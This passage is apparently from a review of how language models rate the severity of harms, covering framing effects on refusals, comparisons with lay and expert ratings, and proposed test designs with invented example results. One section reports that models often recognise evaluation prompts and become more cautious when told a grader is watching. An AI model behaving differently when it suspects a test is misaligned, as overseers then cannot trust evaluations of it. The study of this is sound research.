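In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four different framings. They compared each framing with the original for each model, making 140 comparisons. When a language model scored the answers, 21 of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A cruder method based on keywords found only one significant difference.

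Telling the models that the situation was real lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered it to 13.2%. These were the largest average effects. Measured by the keyword method, compliance was over 17% in all three cases. Hypothetical wording substantially raised compliance in a few models but had almost no effect on the average.

The keyword method's poor performance also casts doubt on the 5.8-point drop. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behavior mainly with a simple scoring rule, and a better one might have sorted many ambiguous answers differently. They checked for random noise by repeating identical harmless prompts and found almost none. But they didn't add an equally long, neutral phrase to the harmful requests, so some of the differences could come from adding any extra text.

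Even a well-measured refusal rate is only indirect evidence of how severe a model judges a harm to be. A model may refuse because it judges the harm severe, because it thinks the user is likely to cause it, or because the request resembles ones it learned to refuse in training. Labeling a request hypothetical could reduce refusals by making the user seem less likely to act, without changing the model's estimate of the harm.

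A low rate of harmful actions can also be misleading. In Jaipersaud and Creager's most realistic test, Qwen had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox. It took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, but in 84% it neither took that action nor refused. Counting those runs as refusals would have greatly overstated how often Qwen refused.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Hypothetical cases often look like exam questions, so a model may suspect that someone is testing it. In the experiment with 2,587 tasks, signs of this suspicion appeared in 1.7% of the model's written reasoning for real tasks and 3.9% for hypothetical ones. The increase is small, although a model could suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

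Nayan and colleagues also had 37 open models classify conversations as tests or ordinary use, and 24 of the models did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. On another set of prompts, where the format no longer revealed the purpose, the best score was only 0.622. Many of the models were apparently recognizing the typical layout of a test.

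When a model suspects it is being tested, its caution is hard to interpret. Compliance fell both when the prompt called the situation real and when it mentioned a grader. A model might be more careful because it thinks someone could get hurt or because it thinks its answer is being graded, and the compliance rate is similar in both cases.

Nayan and colleagues found that models that were better at spotting tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79. The relationship held after they accounted for model size. This counts against the idea that framing matters most to models that are good at detecting tests. It doesn't rule out that suspicion of being tested affects the models' behavior, because a model that recognizes every version as a test would also behave consistently.

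### Three measurements for the chlorine leak

A tester can measure severity, reality and action separately, using a new conversation for each so that one answer doesn't influence another:

1. **Severity.** Give the full account, including the hospital stay and the recovery. Ask, "Taking the events exactly as written, how serious is the harm to the workers, from 0 to 100?"
2. **Reality.** Stop the account when the workers have just breathed in the gas. Ask, "How likely is it that this is really happening, from 0% to 100%?"
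3. **Action.** Use the same unfinished account and ask, "What should they do?" Record whether the reply tells them to get medical help immediately.

Each account needs a plain version, a hypothetical version that starts with "Suppose", and a fictional version that starts with "In my novel". A fourth version could start with "In my notes". It adds about as many words as the novel version but doesn't suggest that the leak is imaginary. Here are some invented results:

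| Version | Severity | Chance that it is real | Replies urging immediate help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61 | 92% | 98% |
| Notes | 60 | 89% | 97% |
| Hypothetical | 60 | 20% | 70% |
| Novel | 59 | 3% | 5% |

This model's severity ratings are steady, and the changes in its advice make sense given the probability it assigns to the leak being real. It urges getting help in 70% of its replies to the hypothetical version. That is reasonable even if the chance of a real leak is only 20%, because a sentence of safety advice adds little to a reply and three people may be struggling to breathe.

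If severity had dropped to 45 in the novel but stayed at 60 in the notes, the fictional label would have changed the estimate of harm. If the model judged the plain and hypothetical versions equally likely to be real but gave less urgent advice in the hypothetical one, the label would have changed its advice without changing its estimate of whether the case was real. The test still needs a control that changes the meaning of the case. If one worker dies, severity should rise about as much in the novel as in the plain version.

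When measuring severity, the tester can control for suspicion by telling the model in every version that it is taking part in a study. Each version then contains a similar sign of a test, so suspicion is less likely to explain a difference between them. This works poorly for measuring advice, because a model told about the study may respond more cautiously than it would to an ordinary user. For advice, it is better to make all the versions look like everyday messages, with the same typing style and amount of detail.

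## How closely do models' ratings match those of lay people and experts?

In most published comparisons, language models rank harms in roughly the same order as people do. They differ more from people in how high they rate the harms, often rating them lower. Models also tend to agree with each other more than people do. Most of these comparisons used only one wording of each case, so they can't show whether the match would hold if the wording changed.

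### Order, level and spread

Suppose people give three injuries average ratings of 20, 50 and 80 out of 100. Here are three invented models that each match people in some respects but not in others:

| Rater | Mild injury | Moderate injury | Severe injury | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 50 | 80 | |
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 70 | Level: every rating is 10 points lower |
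| Model B | 40 | 50 | 60 | Spread: the ratings are closer together |
| Model C | 20 | 80 | 50 | Order: two injuries have swapped places |

A correlation reveals only model C's error, because models A and B both correlate perfectly with people. The average difference reveals only model A's error. A standard formula splits the gap between two sets of ratings into three parts:

average squared gap = (difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)² + 2 × SD of people × SD of model × (1 − correlation)

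SD is the standard deviation of the ratings across events. The three terms measure differences in level, spread and (approximately) order.

Spread can also mean how much raters disagree about the same event. If twenty models all rate a burn 50 while people's ratings range from 10 to 90, the averages may match, but the models' ratings don't show that people disagree.

### Lower ratings than experts give

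In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) had five models and 50 technology and security professionals read a fictional supplier's answers to 18 questions about its security and score the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The answers were mostly worded in reassuring terms. Each model scored all the answers five times.

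| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with all 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 32 senior staff and specialists | 3.87 | |
| 18 less senior staff | 3.12 | |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 |

The five models' averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with people's, but were 1.66 points lower on average. When the formula is applied to the published averages, this difference in level accounts for about 91% of the squared gap between the two sets of ratings. The correlation also depends heavily on one answer, in which the supplier admitted that it had listed only 85% of its software. People and models both rated this answer the riskiest, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.66.

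Pinto and colleagues conclude that models systematically underestimate cybersecurity risk. This assumes that the people's ratings were right, which can't be checked because the supplier was fictional. Only 21 of the 50 people worked mainly in information security, and the group's ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. ChatGPT 5's ratings were not reliably different from those of the less senior staff. People may have given higher ratings more because they were less willing to trust a supplier's account of its own security than because they thought a breach would be worse.

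Low ratings matter most when a system has to pick out emergencies. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, on 100 transcripts from a German crisis line for young people. The model and four trained psychologists decided which of 16 suicide risk factors were present, such as a suicide plan or a previous attempt. A weighted total then put each case in one of four levels. Going by the psychologists' majority ratings, there were 25 cases at each level. The table shows how often the model chose the same level as the psychologists:

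| Prompt | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 93% | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Question with examples | 50% | 42% | 48% | 31% |
| Question with step-by-step reasoning | 50% | 40% | 23% | 30% |

When the prompt contained only the question, the model missed nearly all of the high-risk and very high-risk cases, and it rated about half of all cases above low risk as low risk. Yet its repeated ratings at the two highest levels agreed perfectly, while the psychologists' reliability at those levels was 0.63 and 0.76. On high-risk cases, the paper's main measure of agreement with the psychologists was also higher for this prompt than for the other two, even though the model caught only 5% of those cases with it. A tester who looked only at consistency and this agreement measure could have picked the most dangerous prompt.

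These results are weak evidence about current models. Mixtral is old, and for each question it received at most five excerpts of a conversation, which may not have included the most worrying passage.

Newer evidence comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI tools would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same while playing five invented experts with different backgrounds. Both groups estimated the parts of this formula:

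yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human experts on average and never more than 15% away. For the other quantities, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The formula multiplies these errors together, so if a model's estimates of all three quantities were half the experts', its total would be an eighth of theirs. In the study, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

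That gap is partly due to a few very high values among the human experts, whose mean was above their 75th percentile. The gap between medians is probably smaller. The simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts did, which is unsurprising because one model played all five.

The simulated experts also made an error that a tester could detect without human ratings. They sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, even though the more capable system could do every task the other could. The human experts' total estimates rose steadily with capability, although one expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI.

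### Errors that cancel out

Models' average rating can match people's even if the models rate some topics too low and others too high. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected patterns in stories written by 23 models, such as giving poor characters little education. They then asked the same models and 247 UK residents to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each pattern reinforces a harmful stereotype.

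The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with people's and were only 0.11 points lower on average. But the models rated stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration as less harmful than people did, and those about gender and transgender identity as more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that safety training has concentrated on the second set of stereotypes, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by changing the training.

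They also report that models and people agreed 77% of the time on whether a pattern was harmful or benign. However, a rater who called every pattern benign would have agreed with people 85% of the time, because people classified only 118 of the 784 patterns as harmful. The correlation is better evidence of agreement, and it may understate the match because each pattern had only about eight human ratings.

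A test of stakes could have the same problem if it combined injuries, financial losses and threats. Reporting the average error for each type of harm would show whether a model that seems accurate overall underrates one of them.

### Matching people who disagree

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied messages that people disagree about. They chose 150 model-written messages to an AI assistant, mostly from the middle of a range that ran from harmless to clearly harmful. One hundred Americans rated every message from 0 to 100, assuming the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer.

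People largely agreed about the extremes. Three obviously harmful messages added as a check averaged 92, and three harmless ones averaged 7. They disagreed most about messages in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. That question could come from a researcher or from someone in danger.

People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Features of the messages, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

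The researchers then had models predict people's ratings of 50 messages. They first gave some models ratings of the other 100 messages, either those of the person whose ratings the model had to predict or the average over everyone.

| Predictor | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 39 |
| WildGuard, a specialized safety classifier | 36 |
| GPT-4.1, no example ratings | 26 |
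| GPT-4.1, average ratings as examples | 25 |
| GPT-4.1, the person's own ratings as examples | 20 |

GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4.1. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers calculated the error separately for each person and then averaged it, so the 25 and 26 are not distances from the average human rating. Even a model that predicted every average perfectly would have a large error on this measure, because individuals differ from the average. The study therefore shows how well models predict individuals' ratings, but not how closely they match the public as a whole.

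Before rounding, the error was about 6 points lower when predictions were based on a person's own ratings rather than on average ratings. Some of that gain may come from learning what the person considers harmful, and some from learning how they use the scale. Someone who gives high ratings to everything is easier to predict after 100 examples, whatever their values.

People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The stories varied in income, age at death and hardship at work, among other things. The choices measure preferences rather than severity, but they depend on how bad people consider an early death or a miserable job.

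| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice as a random person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |

GPT-5.4's choice was a better guide to a person's choice than another person's choice was. Part of the reason is that the model was more consistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that each rater answers at random some share ε of the time and otherwise follows a fixed preference. In that case:

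correlation between first and repeated choices = (1 − ε)²

The correlation was 0.49 for people, which gives an ε of about 30%. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, it was 0.83, which gives an ε of about 9%. After allowing for this noise and for real differences between people, the researchers estimate that the model picked the life most people truly preferred 86% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

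Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting people's choices but moved its tradeoffs further from theirs. The published coefficients imply that without reasoning, the model gave a longer life, relative to income, about 45% more weight than people did, and avoiding hardship at work about 30% less, though neither difference was statistically reliable. With reasoning, it gave a longer life about 127% more weight, which was a reliable difference, and avoiding hardship about 75% more.

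The clearest difference in spread comes from a question about the future of AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. An earlier survey asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question.

| | AI researchers | Models |
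|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Whether the models' estimates were higher than the researchers' depends on which average is used. The typical model gave a higher estimate than the typical researcher, but the models' mean was lower because a minority of very high estimates pulled up the researchers' mean. Other groups' estimates also vary too much to give a single human figure for comparison. Kauk cites research in which experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, differed by roughly a factor of ten, and a survey in which the public's estimates varied widely.

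Each model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher answered once, but that explains little of the difference in spread. Based on the study's reliability figures, single answers from the models would vary only about 25% more. A more likely reason is that the models learned from much of the same text, possibly including the survey and its results. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts. The 241 models' answers are therefore far from independent, and their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

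Kauk also estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did but didn't give higher estimates.

### The missing comparison with hazard surveys

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of current models' ratings with human ratings for either the classic list of 30 hazards or the items in the Basel Risk Norms. This is surprising, because the human ratings already exist and the test would take little work. The 30 hazards would show whether a model's ranking is closer to the lay groups' or the experts'. The Basel items would allow a more precise comparison of the ratings' order, level and spread.

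A close match would be hard to interpret, though, because a model could reproduce a famous ranking from memory and still misjudge a hazard that wasn't on the list. Models have probably read about the 1970s rankings many times, and the Basel ratings have been public since 2024. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting GPT-5.4's choices before they published the human results. A tester could do the same with new hazards, or with short accounts of events, which are closer to what users describe.

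### Why agreement doesn't show stability

When choosing between lives, GPT-5.4 resembled people overall but reacted differently to the order of the stories. People were slightly more likely to choose the story that came first. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 favored the second story, and the effect was about five times as strong as in people. With reasoning, it favored the first story, as people did, but the effect was about 1.7 times as strong as theirs.

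If a model and people agree on a neutrally worded scenario, that doesn't show how either would rate it when it is told as a joke or with a euphemism. It also doesn't show that the model is responding to the right facts, since the models that Schröder and colleagues tested matched people closely on the original moral scenarios but often reacted too little when a few words changed the meaning.

The messages in PLURIHARMS do not solve this problem. A model wrote eleven versions for each topic, but they differ in what they request as well as in wording. For example, one asks about the legal steps for buying a gun and another asks how someone might "hypothetically" get one without paperwork, so people should rate them differently.

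A better test would have people and models rate the same events in several matched wordings, with each person seeing only one version of an event. Here are some invented average ratings:

| Rater | Neutral | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 54 |
| Model A | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 54 |
| Model C | 60 | 45 |
| Model D | 48 | 48 |

A comparison in neutral wording would give models A, B and C the same score. A rewording test without human ratings would score A and D as equally steady, and would not show that D's neutral rating is 12 points lower than people's. Only the combined test distinguishes all four models.

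The tester also has to decide what counts as a good result. Compared with people who read the same casual text, model B is exactly right and model A is 6 points too high. But if both versions state the same facts, B shows the same framing effect as people, and A is the better judge of harm. People's ratings of the neutral version are therefore the better standard for accuracy. Their ratings of the casual version still show whether a model is more easily swayed than people are, as model C is.

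The tester should keep the individual human ratings as well as the averages, because averages can hide disagreement. Adding a joke to an account might leave people's average rating at 60 but split them into those who think the speaker is coping and those who think nothing much happened. A model that answered 60 with and without the joke would match both averages but not reflect the new disagreement.

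Such a test could be run with only 80 people. Forty events in four wordings, each with one version that keeps the original facts and one that changes them, make 320 texts. If each person rates 40 texts, one for each event, every text can get ten ratings.
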